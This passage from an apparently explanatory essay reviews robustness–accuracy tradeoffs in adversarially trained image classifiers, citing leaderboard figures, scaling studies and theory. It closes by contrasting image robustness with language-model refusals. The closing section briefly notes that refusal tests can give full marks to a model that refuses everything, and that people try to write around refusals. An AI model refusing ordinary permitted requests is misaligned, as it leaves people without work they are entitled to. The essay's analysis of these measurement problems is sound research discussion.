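| 71–80 | 48.3 | 85.4 |

Across these groups, the more robust classifiers are also more accurate, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found. Better methods, larger networks and more data have raised both scores. The pattern does not hold at the bottom of the list, where six of the 11 classifiers with robust accuracy below 37% have ordinary accuracy above 90%. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which classifiers are compared.

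Size can also affect robustness among models trained in many different ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. Data quality, network design and training objective mattered more.

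The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard has an ordinary accuracy of 93.7% and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for an influential entry from 2018. Its ordinary accuracy is only about one point below that of the leaderboard's example of an ordinary network, which scores 94.8% and 0%. This gap may understate how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the leading entry is a larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, about six points above the leading entry.

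The gap is wider on harder datasets. On ImageNet, the most robust classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel also compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found average gaps of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Even these comparisons are between separately trained models, and in about half of them the designs are similar but not the same. The newest classifier Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures don't include any later progress.

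Some RobustBench entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, one such combination has an ordinary accuracy of 83.1% and a robust accuracy of 41.8%, while the most robust entry has 75.2% and 42.7%. The combination is about eight points more accurate and only about one point less robust. Judging the tradeoff from the most robust entry alone would therefore overestimate how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be robust.

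Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the leading CIFAR-10 entry. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with larger networks and more data. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. This result also weakens the argument from the distance between classes, because an attack can make people unsure that a picture shows a horse without bringing it close to any known picture of another animal.

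Theoretical work has moved towards measuring the loss. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that if a classifier is flexible enough, robustness can move the boundary between two classes only a limited distance from its best position. That distance is at most proportional to ε if the best boundary is smooth enough, and to √ε otherwise. Even a small shift can change many of the classifier's answers if many examples lie near the boundary, as they do in the toy distribution.

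The loss of accuracy reflected a real limit of the methods and data of 2018, and part of that loss remains. The impossibility proof is still correct for its toy distribution. Neither result establishes what is possible on natural images, and neither do the measured distances between classes.

### Where the parallel with language models fails

In image classification, a small alteration is never supposed to change the right answer, but changing a few words in a request often should change how a language model responds. A question about how to kill a process on a computer differs by one word from a question about how to kill a person, and a model has to treat them differently. Harmful and harmless requests can even be identical, so there is no guaranteed distance between the two classes, and the argument Yang and colleagues made for images has no direct equivalent for language.

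The two scores are also related differently in image classifiers than in tests of refusal. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and a classifier that is bad at recognising images must do badly on both. Tests of refusal usually use separate sets of harmful and harmless requests, and a model that refuses everything gets full marks on the harmful set.

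Image researchers also agree on what counts as a mistake, except when an attack changes an image so that it no longer fits its label. They can cap how much an attacker changes each pixel, whereas someone trying to get around a language model's refusals can write anything. CIFAR-10 networks are small enough for many groups to train, so dozens of teams have tried to improve on one another's published methods using the same data and attacks. Few outsiders can retrain a leading language model, so a tradeoff between its safety properties could go unchallenged for longer simply because fewer people can look for a better method.
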